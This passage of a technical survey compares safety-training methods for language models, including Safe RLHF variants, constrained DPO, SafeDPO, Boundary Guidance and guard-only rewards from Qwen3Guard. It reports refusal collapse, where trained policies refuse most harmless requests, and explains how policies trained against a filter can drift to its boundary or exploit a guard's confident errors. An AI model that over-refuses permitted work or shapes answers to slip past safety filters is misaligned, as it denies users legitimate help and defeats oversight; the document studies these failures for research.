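| | rectified penalty | +1.01 | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | starting model | – | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| | rectified penalty | +0.16 | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

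The rectified penalty produced safe answers more often than Safe RLHF in every comparison and did not lower the average reward. The safety gain was larger for the smaller policy when scored by the cost model, but about the same for both policies when graded by GPT-4. The cost model's scores probably overstate safety because the policies were trained against it. GPT-4, which graded answers to a partly different set of prompts, still judged roughly 30% of them unsafe after rectified training.

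### Fixed penalties and the choice of cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use rectification, but they keep λ fixed and apply the operation to the average:

$$
\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d,\; 0\big)
$$

In this formula *d* is the limit itself. The penalty is zero when the average cost is within this limit, so there is no multiplier to adjust. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least *R*_max/ε, where *R*_max is the largest absolute value the reward can take. For example, with rewards between −10 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would need to be at least 100. In practice they use a moderate λ without calculating *R*_max. The proof also applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find.

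Because the limit applies to the average, the mixture of good answers and unsafe doses could escape the penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and argue that constraining every answer would make training brittle because it would concentrate on the worst violation. This objection applies less to Peng and colleagues' method, which averages the violations over all answers.

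The two Safe RLHF papers also disagree about how to compute the cost. Pandit and colleagues use a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, which is in effect a guard. They object to training on harmlessness rankings because five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and give the less cautious of two safe answers a cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and Dai and colleagues' cost model rates the reply unsafe even though it only suggests calling a locksmith or waiting.

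Dai and colleagues had found the opposite. When they used a safety classifier's logits as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their own cost model. Neither comparison settles how a current guard would perform, because Dai and colleagues made theirs in 2023 and Pandit and colleagues evaluated their classifier partly on a dataset they had built themselves. Pandit and colleagues also labelled any answer unsafe if it contained information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's purpose. Training a policy under this rule encourages it to refuse many legitimate questions.

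### Allowing for sampling error

A policy can also appear to meet an average limit by luck, because developers can only estimate its average cost from a sample of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two stages. During training, they add a margin to the estimated cost, which grows with the spread of the costs, and require the total to stay within the limit. They then test the finished policy on prompts they had set aside and compute an upper bound on its average cost:

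$$
U = \bar{C} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\; q_{1-\delta}
$$

Here *C̄* is the mean cost on the *m* test prompts, *s* is the standard deviation, and *q* comes from Student's t-distribution. If *U* is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. For example, suppose the mean cost on 4,000 prompts is −0.2, the standard deviation is 15 and δ is 0.1. The upper bound is then about +0.1, so the policy fails a limit of 0 even though its mean cost is below that limit. A mean of −0.5 would pass.

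The probability of returning a policy that breaks the limit is at most δ, if the test's statistical assumptions hold and users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In 30 trials with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, none of the policies broke a limit of 0. In one trial per limit with Llama-3.2-3B, the high-confidence version met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while ordinary Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. For helpfulness, it preferred the high-confidence version on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF on 30. For harmlessness, it preferred the high-confidence version on 46 and Safe RLHF on 29.

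This guarantee has two weaknesses. It covers the average cost, so a low-cost answer can still offset a high-cost one. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also trained their cost model with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, without the label terms that fix the zero point. A limit of 0 therefore has no clear meaning in terms of safe and unsafe answers, even if the policy meets it with high confidence.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. It aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained policy is no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost. Caution on some prompts could then no longer offset severe harms on others, unless the reference policy produced such harms just as often. The paper reports more harmless answers than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness.

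### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without generating new answers during training. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. The policy learns only from these pairs, so a developer can add safety by changing which answer is marked as preferred.

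Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, score both answers in each pair by *R* − λ*C*, where *R* comes from a reward model and *C* from a cost model. They then draw new preferences from the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores. After training on these preferences, they measure the policy's average cost, adjust λ and repeat.

In a test with 2,000 prompts, Llama-2-7B trained with plain DPO had an average reward of 6.2 and an average cost of 12.5. Constrained DPO with λ = 0.4 had an average reward of 4.3 and an average cost of −0.6, just within the limit of 0. The costs at this setting had a standard deviation of 16.7, so many individual answers were probably far above the limit. With λ = 1, the average reward fell to 2.9 and the average cost to −9.5. The first model from Safe RLHF had a reward of 0.4 and a cost of −11.6, but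 it started from Alpaca-7B, so the difference is not due to the method alone.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses safety labels and needs neither a cost model nor a λ. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO reverses any pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. It also adds a margin to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. In the paracetamol example, it would reverse a preference for D over A but keep a preference for A over the refusal, because both of those answers are safe. *BSO* describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the original constrained objective.

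Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their slides report nearly 100% safety but acknowledge greater conservativeness as the trade-off. Reversing pairs ranks every refusal above an unsafe answer, though it does not rank refusals above safe, useful answers.

### Comparisons at 3 billion parameters

The first Safe RLHF experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model. Later researchers trained smaller policies with Safe RLHF, as well as with the rectified penalty and the high-confidence limit. The smallest was Qwen2-1.5B, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained. Liu, Zheng and Sun tested constrained DPO at 7 billion parameters.

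Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues compared Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They also tried a method that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates several answers, and the system shows the user the one with the highest *R* − λ*C*. The average cost of the selected answers falls as λ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the smallest λ that meets the limit.

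For Llama-3.2-3B, this λ was 0.6. With no safety penalty, the selected answers were very harmful, while a λ of 2 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. At 0.6 the method was more helpful than SafeDPO and similarly harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best balance. These scores came from 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings also put Safe RLHF first but barely differed between the three values of λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so they may not measure the two qualities separately.

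Selecting among several answers avoids retraining but is poorly suited to a phone, which would have to generate every candidate and run both scoring models for each question.

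## Boundary Guidance: rewarding answers the guard can judge with confidence

The penalties and limits described so far treat a lower cost as better, or at least no worse. Boundary Guidance, Ball and Haupt's method, instead rewards distance from the decision boundary in either direction, so an answer with a *t* of 0.98 earns the same bonus as one with a *t* of 0.02. This makes more sense in a compound system, where the filter replaces the 0.98 answer with a refusal and shows the user the 0.02 answer, though it looks perverse as safety training.

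### Training a policy to pass the filter

Ball and Haupt argue that training a policy simply to get past the guard that screens its answers leaves those answers close to the guard's decision boundary, where guards make the most mistakes. Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer that the guard lets through and 0 for one that it blocks. An answer with a *t* of 0.49 then earns as much as one with a *t* of 0.01, so training stops lowering *t* once the answer passes. Some of the answers near the boundary will be harmful ones that the policy has altered just enough to pass. Others will be harmless, but a small change of wording or topic can make the guard block them, so that the user gets a refusal.

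How much answers crowd near the boundary should depend on the reward. If the reward is 1 − *t*, an answer with *t* = 0.49 can still increase its reward by moving to 0.01, so training keeps pushing answers well past the boundary. Ball and Haupt did not train a policy only to pass the filter, so their experiments do not test the predicted crowding.

A system can also handle borderline answers by sending only the conversations that a first classifier classifies with low confidence to a second one, or by using a classifier to adjust the policy's word choices during generation. Both methods need extra computation after deployment, which is a drawback on a phone. Boundary Guidance does its extra computation during training, though it still assumes that a filter will run after deployment.

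### Why the boundary is the worst place for an answer

Ball and Haupt prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an answer is worth least to the system when it lies exactly on the boundary. Let *U*₀(*t*) be the average value of showing an answer with unsafe probability *t*, as judged by whoever runs the system, and let *U*₁(*t*) be the average value of blocking it. Their Theorem 1 assumes that *U*₀ never rises as *t* rises and that *U*₁ never falls. It also assumes that the developer has put the threshold τ at the point where showing and blocking are equally good, so that *U*₀(τ) = *U*₁(τ). If the filter always takes the better option, the value of the system is

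$$
U(t) = \max\{U_0(t),\,U_1(t)\},
$$

and the theorem states that *U*(*t*) ≥ *U*(τ) for every *t*. Moving away from τ on either side never lowers the value.

The proof takes one line for each side. For any *t* at or below τ,

$$
U_1(t) \le U_1(\tau) = U_0(\tau) \le U_0(t).
$$

Showing the answer is therefore at least as good as blocking it, so *U* equals *U*₀, which never rises as *t* increases towards τ. Above τ, blocking is at least as good as showing, so *U* equals the value of blocking, which never falls as *t* increases.

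To illustrate the shape of *U* with invented numbers, suppose that showing a safe answer is worth 2, showing an unsafe one −3, blocking a safe one −1 and blocking an unsafe one 0. If *t* is the true probability of harm, showing the answer has expected value *U*₀ = 2 − 5*t* and blocking it has expected value *U*₁ = *t* − 1. The two lines cross at *t* = 0.5, where the system's value is −0.5, compared with 2 at *t* = 0 and 0 at *t* = 1.

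Both ends are better than the middle, but they are not equally good. Ball and Haupt's theorem allows for this because it treats each side of the boundary separately. Ball and Haupt also describe the system's value as a function that rises with the distance |*t* − τ|, but this does not follow from the theorem. In the example, an answer at 0.4 is worth 0 and an answer at 0.9 is worth −0.1. A reward based on distance would favour the second answer, which is worse, because it is four times as far from the boundary.

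The argument depends only partly on the third assumption. If the developer has put the threshold in the wrong place, the filter no longer always takes the better option, but moving further from the threshold on the same side still never lowers the system's value. Only comparisons between answers on opposite sides of the threshold become less reliable.

### The assumption about the guard

Why should blocking become more valuable as *t* rises? Ball and Haupt derive this from a condition on the guard, which is that answers with a higher *t* are at least as likely to be unsafe. Write *p*(*t*) for the share of answers with score *t* that really are unsafe, and *b* for the value of blocking an answer of either kind. Then

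$$
U_1(t) = (1-p(t))\,b_{\text{safe}}(t) + p(t)\,b_{\text{unsafe}}(t).
$$

As *t* rises, *p*(*t*) rises or stays level, which shifts weight from the first term to the second. If blocking an unsafe answer is worth at least as much as blocking a safe one, this shift cannot lower the total. The derivative shows the same thing:

$$
U_1' = (1-p)\,b_{\text{safe}}' + p\,b_{\text{unsafe}}' + p'\,(b_{\text{unsafe}} - b_{\text{safe}}).
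$$

As just explained, the last term cannot be negative. The first two terms cannot be negative either if, within each kind of answer, the value of blocking does not fall as *t* rises. A similar argument applies to the value of showing an answer.

The condition on *p*(*t*) is weaker than calibration, because Ball and Haupt's proof requires only that *p*(*t*) never falls as *t* rises. A guard can satisfy it even if answers with a *t* of 0.99 are unsafe 70% of the time, as long as answers with a lower *t* are unsafe no more often than that.

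### The reward

The reward adds the distance from the boundary, which Ball and Haupt call the margin, to the reward model's score:

$$
R(x,y) = u(x,y) + \lambda\,|t(x,y) - 0.5|
$$

In the main experiment, λ is 1. The margin is 0 for an answer on the boundary and 0.5 for one that the guard puts at either extreme. They chose this margin for its simplicity, and any other increasing function of the distance from the boundary would fit their argument equally well.

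The margin term pushes an answer at 0.4 towards 0 and an answer at 0.6 towards 1, so any preference between safe and unsafe answers has to come from *u*. Ball and Haupt intend the push towards 1, because a blatantly unsafe answer is easier for the filter to catch. In their tests, a reward without *u* made the smallest policy refuse almost everything, and a reward whose direction depended on whether a guard classified the prompt as harmful made every policy less helpful.

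### Models, prompts and training

Ball and Haupt trained four instruction-tuned policies: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Llama Guard 2 supplied *t*, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model supplied *u*. Only the smallest policy counts as a small language model as defined here.

Ball and Haupt used GRPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each layer. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a full update would change a million weights, while a correction of rank 16, the rank they used, has 32,000. They also stored the models' weights in 4 bits each to save memory.

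The 7,880 training prompts came from three sources:

| Type of prompt | Number | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 4,000 | 51% | a collection from Ball's earlier work on jailbreaks |
| Ordinary requests | 3,000 | 38% | Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions |
| Openly harmful questions | 880 | 11% | HarmfulQA |

Each policy went through these prompts once. Answers in training were limited to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, which is enough for a refusal or a short explanation but cuts off most recipes, essays and detailed instructions, harmful or not. The policies therefore learned mainly from the beginnings of answers.

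### How GPT-4.1 graded the answers

GPT-4.1 scored each answer that passed the filter separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. On the helpfulness scale, 1 means the answer has no value to the user, as with a flat refusal or an irrelevant reply. A 2 means it does not help directly but teaches the user something about safety or improves their well-being. A 3 means it gives a partial answer or a useful alternative, and a 4 means it gives a full and detailed answer. To score harmfulness, GPT-4.1 identified the main type of harm, assessed how likely and how severe it was, and then gave a score from 0 (negligible) to 3 (high).

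Blocked answers skipped the judge and automatically scored 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmfulness. These scores do not depend on *t*, so raising *t* from 0.6 to 0.99 for an already blocked answer leaves them unchanged, even though it raises the training reward by 0.39. A blocked answer also scores lower than a good refusal. A policy can get a 2 for helpfulness by declining to help with a weapon and explaining the danger, but it gets a 1 if it writes the instructions and relies on the filter to block them.

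The overall scores are averages over held-out test prompts, weighted by each prompt type's share of the training data. About half of every score therefore comes from jailbreak attempts, a much larger share than in most assistants' ordinary use. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method's value depends on the mix of prompts, because its effects differ by prompt type.

They looked for Pareto improvements, which make either helpfulness or safety better without making the other worse. Developers disagree about how much helpfulness to give up for safety, but a Pareto improvement is welcome however they weigh the two.

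### Results for the four policies

The table compares three versions of each policy, all with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. "Start" is the policy before Ball and Haupt's fine-tuning, "*u* only" is the policy after training on the reward model alone, and "*u* + margin" is the policy after Boundary Guidance.

| Policy | Helpfulness: start | *u* only | *u* + margin | Harmfulness: start | *u* only | *u* + margin |
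|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.38 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.76 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.65 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Boundary Guidance lowered harmfulness in all four cases compared with the starting policies. The starting scores already include the filter, so this improves on the filter alone. Helpfulness showed a statistically significant rise for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and for Gemma. The small gain at 7 billion parameters and the loss of 0.05 at 14 billion were not significant.

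The harmfulness scores were low from the start, with an average of 0.19. That could mean that 19 answers in 100 scored 1 or that about 6 in 100 scored 3, which are very different situations for a developer. The fall to 0.04 is a large improvement in either case.

Ball and Haupt also checked whether training had moved *t* away from the boundary. On jailbreak prompts, the share of answers with a *t* below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80% to 97% for the smallest policy and from 92% to 100% for the largest. On openly harmful questions, the shares ranged from 87% to 98% before training and were all at least 98% afterward. On ordinary requests, they had almost no room to change. These figures combine both extremes, so we can't tell from them how many answers became clearly safe and how many clearly unsafe. Helpfulness mostly held up, which suggests that the filter was not blocking many more answers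 than before.

Ball and Haupt doubled the weight of the margin term for the 7-billion-parameter policy, which made practically no difference. Helpfulness was 2.74 instead of 2.75. They report harmfulness of 0.04 with the doubled weight and 0.03 with the original, but their main results also give 0.04 for the original, so the gap is no larger than rounding.

### How much the guard adds to the reward model

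Comparing the "*u* only" and "*u* + margin" columns isolates the effect of the margin term. This comparison is much less favourable to Boundary Guidance than the one with the starting policies, which mixes the effect of the margin term with that of *u*.

For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, adding the margin term lowered helpfulness by 0.12 and raised harmfulness by 0.03 compared with using the reward model alone. At 7 billion parameters, the two versions were indistinguishable. At 14 billion, the margin term lowered helpfulness by 0.08 points, and the 0.01 drop in harmfulness was not significant. The margin term clearly helped only Gemma. Training on *u* alone raised its harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.11, while the version with the margin term scored 0.04 and was just as helpful.

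Most of the improvement over the three starting Qwen policies therefore seems to come from the reward model. The Skywork model's scores reflect harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so maximising *u* already discourages harmful answers. Ball and Haupt suggest that the large gain for their smallest policy came from distilling what the larger reward model had learned about good answers.

All of these comparisons use a single training run for each version. Ball and Haupt tested for significance across prompts, which shows that one trained policy differs from another on this kind of prompt, but not that the difference would appear again if they repeated the training with different random choices. A gap of 0.12 could plausibly appear again, but gaps of 0.01 or 0.03 may well not. The benefit for Gemma also needs a second run before anyone relies on it, because it is the only clear evidence for adding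 the margin term to *u*.

### The four paracetamol answers under this reward

One possible explanation for the small effect is that *u* and *t* differ in scale. Ball and Haupt write that they used "no scaling" for the reward model, and their algorithm adds its output directly to the margin. The two models have equal weights in the main experiment, which Ball and Haupt describe as contributing equally, but the influence of each term also depends on how much it varies between answers.

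The four invented answers about the daily limit for paracetamol show what this can lead to:

| Answer | *u* | *t* | Margin | *R* with λ = 1 | *R* with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the daily limit and a warning | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6.20 | 6.40 |
| B: stays vague | 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| C: refuses | −4 | 0.02 | 0.48 | −3.52 | −3.04 |
| D: confidently states an unsafe dose | 7 | 0.85 | 0.35 | **7.35** | **7.70** |

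The unsafe dose scores highest with either weight. In GRPO, the advantages for A, B, C and D are +0.73, −0.17, −1.56 and +1.00. With *u* alone, they would be +0.75, −0.17, −1.56 and +0.98. The guard therefore hardly changes what the policy learns, and the small change favours D.

With λ = 1, the margins of two answers can differ by at most 0.5, so the margin term can reverse their order only if their *u* scores are less than 0.5 apart. Doubling the weight raises this limit to 1 point. If the Skywork model's scores for a group of answers typically spread over several points, neither weight would matter much, which would fit the result for the 7-billion-parameter policy. The paper does not report the spread, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

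Raising λ would not make the good answer, A, win, because D is further from the boundary and its lead over A would only grow. At a λ of about 85, the winner changes to the refusal. Putting *u* on a smaller scale by standardizing the scores within the group does not help either, since D still beats A by 1.33 to 0.95. With the same standardized scores and a bonus of 1 − *t* in place of the margin, A would win by 1.45 to 1.13. A therefore loses partly because of the difference in scale and partly because the margin rewards both ends equally.

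In deployment, the filter would block D because its *t* is above 0.5. The user would get a refusal instead of a dangerous dose, but would also miss the correct limit that the policy could have given. On a phone that runs the trained policy without the guard, the user would see the dangerous dose.

The example depends on the reward model mistakenly giving the unsafe dose its highest score. An accurate reward model would score D well below A, and the reward would then work, but such a model would hardly need a guard. The guard is most useful when *u* is wrong and *t* is right, and in this case the margin term does not correct the error.

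One simple alternative is to score what the user will see. The reward *R* gives D 7 points for text that the filter will block. If a blocked answer instead received the score of the refusal that replaces it, D would get −4 and A would easily score highest.

### When the guard is confidently wrong

Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their argument fails if *t* is a poor guide to which answers are more likely to be unsafe, for example when the guard is confidently wrong about some type of harm. A harmful answer with a *t* of 0.01 earns a margin of 0.49, the same as a harmless answer with that *t*.

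*Safety Reconstructed* measures confident mistakes separately from ordinary calibration error, by counting the examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards in the comparison, had a substantially higher rate of these mistakes than LLaDA-Guard. Under Boundary Guidance, each answer misjudged this way would earn a margin above 0.4, out of a possible 0.5. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't make a guard suitable for this reward.

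The theorem describes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy and can make a tolerable guard less reliable. Suppose that 98 of every 100 answers with a very low *t* are of an ordinary kind, of which 1% are unsafe, and that the other 2 belong to a type of harm that the guard always misses. About 3% of the low-scoring answers are then unsafe. If training raises the misjudged type from 2 to 30 in every 100, the unsafe share rises to about 31%, even though the guard has not changed. A developer who had checked the guard only on the original policy's answers would have no warning of this. Harmful answers that open with an apology are a plausible example of the misjudged type, because such openings often misled the guards that Feng and colleagues tested.

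Ball and Haupt rely on GPT-4.1 to catch these cases, because it is independent of Llama Guard 2 and grades the answers that pass the filter. Its average harmfulness grade fell after training, so the policies probably did not learn to produce much harm of a type that the guard misjudges. However, the check is limited because the test prompts come from the same three sources as the training prompts, and because a rare but severe type of harm would barely change the average.

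For future work, Ball and Haupt propose training with several guards, possibly one for each type of harm. An answer that one guard wrongly rates as safe might then lose reward because of another. This would help little if the guards made the same mistakes, which is likely when they are trained on similar data. Ball and Haupt therefore suggest accounting for shared errors in the reward.

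## Training on the guard alone, and how models learn to refuse everything

Dropping the reward model would reduce the compute needed for training and remove the difference in scale, because the guard's output would be the only score left. It would also remove the only term that rewards useful answers. Two research teams have trained policies on the guard's output alone. Some of the policies stayed helpful, while others moved towards refusal collapse, in which a policy refuses nearly everything.

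### Two rewards computed from a guard

The Qwen team pays 1 for a safe answer and nothing for any other. Its policy, Qwen3-4B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, so the reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* requires the guard to label both parts safe:

$$
r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reasoning and the answer are both labelled safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Ball and Haupt instead keep the margin from Boundary Guidance and leave out *u*, so the reward is |*t* − 0.5|. The two rewards score the four paracetamol answers very differently. The table shows the GRPO advantage next to each reward, assuming the Qwen guard labels an answer safe when *t* is below 0.5.

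| Answer | *t* | 1 if safe | Advantage | \|*t* − 0.5\| | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the daily limit and a warning | 0.30 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.20 | −1.54 |
| B: stays vague | 0.10 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.40 | +0.42 |
| C: refuses | 0.02 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.48 | +1.20 |
| D: confidently states an unsafe dose | 0.85 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

The first reward correctly identifies the unsafe dose but gives the helpful answer and the refusal the same score. The second scores the refusal highest and the unsafe dose above the helpful answer. Training on the second would strongly discourage the correct daily limit but barely discourage the dangerous dose.

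Although the first reward does not score refusals higher in this group, it can still train a policy to refuse. Suppose the guard labels 99% of refusals safe, but only 80% of careful attempts to help with a sensitive request, because some of those attempts go too far. The average reward is then 0.99 for refusing and 0.80 for helping. On ordinary requests, nearly every answer is safe, so all the rewards in a group are equal and every advantage is zero. The reward therefore does nothing to stop refusals from spreading to those requests.

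### Qwen3-4B trained on safety verdicts

The Qwen team took all its training prompts from two categories of WildJailbreak, a public dataset, namely plain harmful requests and harmful requests written as jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each prompt, both with written reasoning ("thinking" mode) and without it ("non-thinking" mode). The team then discarded every prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, since the policy can't learn from such groups. This left about 13,700 examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode, with no harmless requests among them.

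Training used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). Like GRPO, it compares answers within a group, but it limits the change in the probability of a whole answer rather than of each token.

A policy can overfit to the guard that trains it, so the Qwen team measured safety with two other models: Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model acting as a judge, and WildGuard, which also counted refusals. The test set contained 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. The next table gives the results in per cent. The "hybrid" rows are for a second reward that also gives credit for helpfulness and penalises refusals.

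| Mode | Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| | guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| | hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |
| Thinking | before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 |
| | guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| | hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 |

The guard-only policy was almost perfectly safe but refused about 19 prompts in 20. About 90% of the test prompts were harmful, and a refusal is a reasonable reply to most of those, so the overall rate makes the problem look worse than it is. The Qwen team does not report refusals of harmless prompts separately, but the totals imply a minimum. If the reported rate covers all 2,210 prompts, refusing all 2,000 harmful ones would give a refusal rate of only 90.5%, so the policy must also have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts (64%) in non-thinking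 mode and about half of them in thinking mode. This is severe over-refusal, though the estimate depends on WildGuard classifying refusals correctly.

The team also tested general ability. Arena-Hard measures how often GPT-4.1 rates the policy's answers to difficult user requests above a reference model's. The other tests cover competition mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

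| Mode | Reward | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | before training | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| | guard only | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| | hybrid | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking | before training | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| | guard only | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| | hybrid | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only policy did slightly better on a mathematics test than before, whereas a policy that refused everything would score zero. Its Arena-Hard score fell by only 1 or 2 points. Qwen3-4B had therefore learned to refuse requests that resembled its training prompts, including many harmless ones, but it still answered other kinds of questions. A developer who looked only at standard ability tests would hardly have noticed the excessive refusals.

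### The hybrid reward

The Qwen team expected the first reward to cause blanket refusals and designed the hybrid reward to prevent them. It takes a helpfulness score *u* from a reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2 and caps that score for unsafe answers and for refusals:

$$
r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,u) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\,u) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
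$$

With the invented scores for the paracetamol question, the good answer stays at 6 and the vague one at 2, while the refusal drops from −4 to −5 and the unsafe dose from 7 to −10. The advantages are +1.25 for the good answer, +0.61 for the vague one, −0.53 for the refusal and −1.34 for the unsafe dose, which is the order a developer would want.

The caps of −10 and −5 only work for a reward model whose ordinary scores are well above them. If WorldPM gave typical helpful answers −12, neither cap would change anything. A refusal with a *u* of −12 would also rank below an unsafe answer capped at −10. The Qwen team does not report the usual range of scores, so another developer could not safely copy the caps to a different reward model.

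Refusals fell to 5% and 6% of the test prompts, below the rate before training, and Arena-Hard scores rose in both modes. The two safety measures give different estimates of how much safety was lost. WildGuard classified 97% to 98% of answers as safe, the figure the Qwen team emphasises. Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of answers as unsafe in non-thinking mode and 16.6% in thinking mode, compared with 0.3% for the guard-only policy. This is still a large improvement on the original model, since Qwen3-235B classified more than half of that model's answers as unsafe.

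Part of the gap may come from the "controversial" label. The guard-only reward explicitly gives nothing for controversial answers. The hybrid formula tests whether an answer is *unsafe*, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* leaves unclear whether "unsafe" includes controversial answers. If it does not, the policy could earn a full helpfulness score for controversial answers, which a stricter judge would mark as unsafe.

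General ability also fell slightly. In thinking mode, the GPQA score fell from 55.9 to 51.2, a bigger drop than under the guard-only reward. The AIME score fell by 2 points, but this could be chance because AIME has only 30 problems a year.

The experiment shows that a different reward prevents the collapse even when every training prompt is harmful. It cannot show which part of the reward prevented it, because the team added the helpfulness score and the cap on refusals at the same time. The helpfulness score might have been enough on its own if WorldPM already gives refusals low scores.

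### A refusal penalty on prompts that deserve a refusal

The cap of −5 applies to every refusal, whatever the user asked for. On a harmful prompt, its effect depends on the other responses in the group. If the policy writes two harmful answers and two refusals, the rewards are −10, −10, −5 and −5, so the refusals have an advantage of +1 and training encourages them.

Later in training, the policy might write three refusals and one safe alternative with a *u* of 1, such as an explanation of the danger. The alternative then has an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal −0.58, so training now discourages refusals that would have been acceptable. The penalty therefore makes refusal an intermediate step in training, because refusing scores better than causing harm but worse than any safe reply that gives the user something.

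The Qwen team illustrates the result with a user who asks how someone might make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. Before training, Qwen3-4B described a rigged staircase and a cover-up in detail. After hybrid training, it left out the method and gave advice on the character's motives, false clues and the consequences of the crime. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had found that their harmlessness data lacked replies similar to this one.

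This works well when a harmful request has a similar harmless version. A request for a stranger's home address has none, and a short refusal is probably the best reply. The penalty still pushes the policy to write something else, which may partly comply with the request. The hybrid policy refused at most 7% of the harmful test prompts outright, and Qwen3-235B did not always rate the other replies as safe.

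Errors in recognising refusals add to the problem. On one test set, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard found 98% of refusals, but about one in six of the answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals. Some cautious and useful replies were probably penalised too.

### Boundary Guidance without the reward model

Ball and Haupt trained their four policies on |*t* − 0.5| alone. They kept the prompts and settings of the main experiment, so 38% of the training prompts were ordinary requests. As before, GPT-4.1 graded the answers after Llama Guard 2 filtered them. The last three columns show the change in helpfulness for each type of prompt.

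| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Ordinary requests | Openly harmful questions | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 → 1.40 | 0.27 → 0.01 | −1.90 | −0.52 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.03 | +0.06 | −0.18 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 → 2.67 | 0.07 → 0.01 | +0.06 | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 → 2.80 | 0.14 → 0.05 | +0.04 | −0.15 | +0.08 |

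The smallest policy's helpfulness on ordinary requests collapsed from 3.14 to 1.24, on a scale where a flat refusal gets the lowest score, 1. That average means that between 76% and 92% of its answers scored 1, depending on how the rest scored. Ball and Haupt read the answers and found that the policy refused almost everything. This collapse went further than Qwen3-4B's because the policy refused everyday instructions as well as prompts that looked dangerous.

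Its small gain on jailbreak attempts is consistent with this, because a refusal that explains the danger can score higher than an answer the filter blocks.

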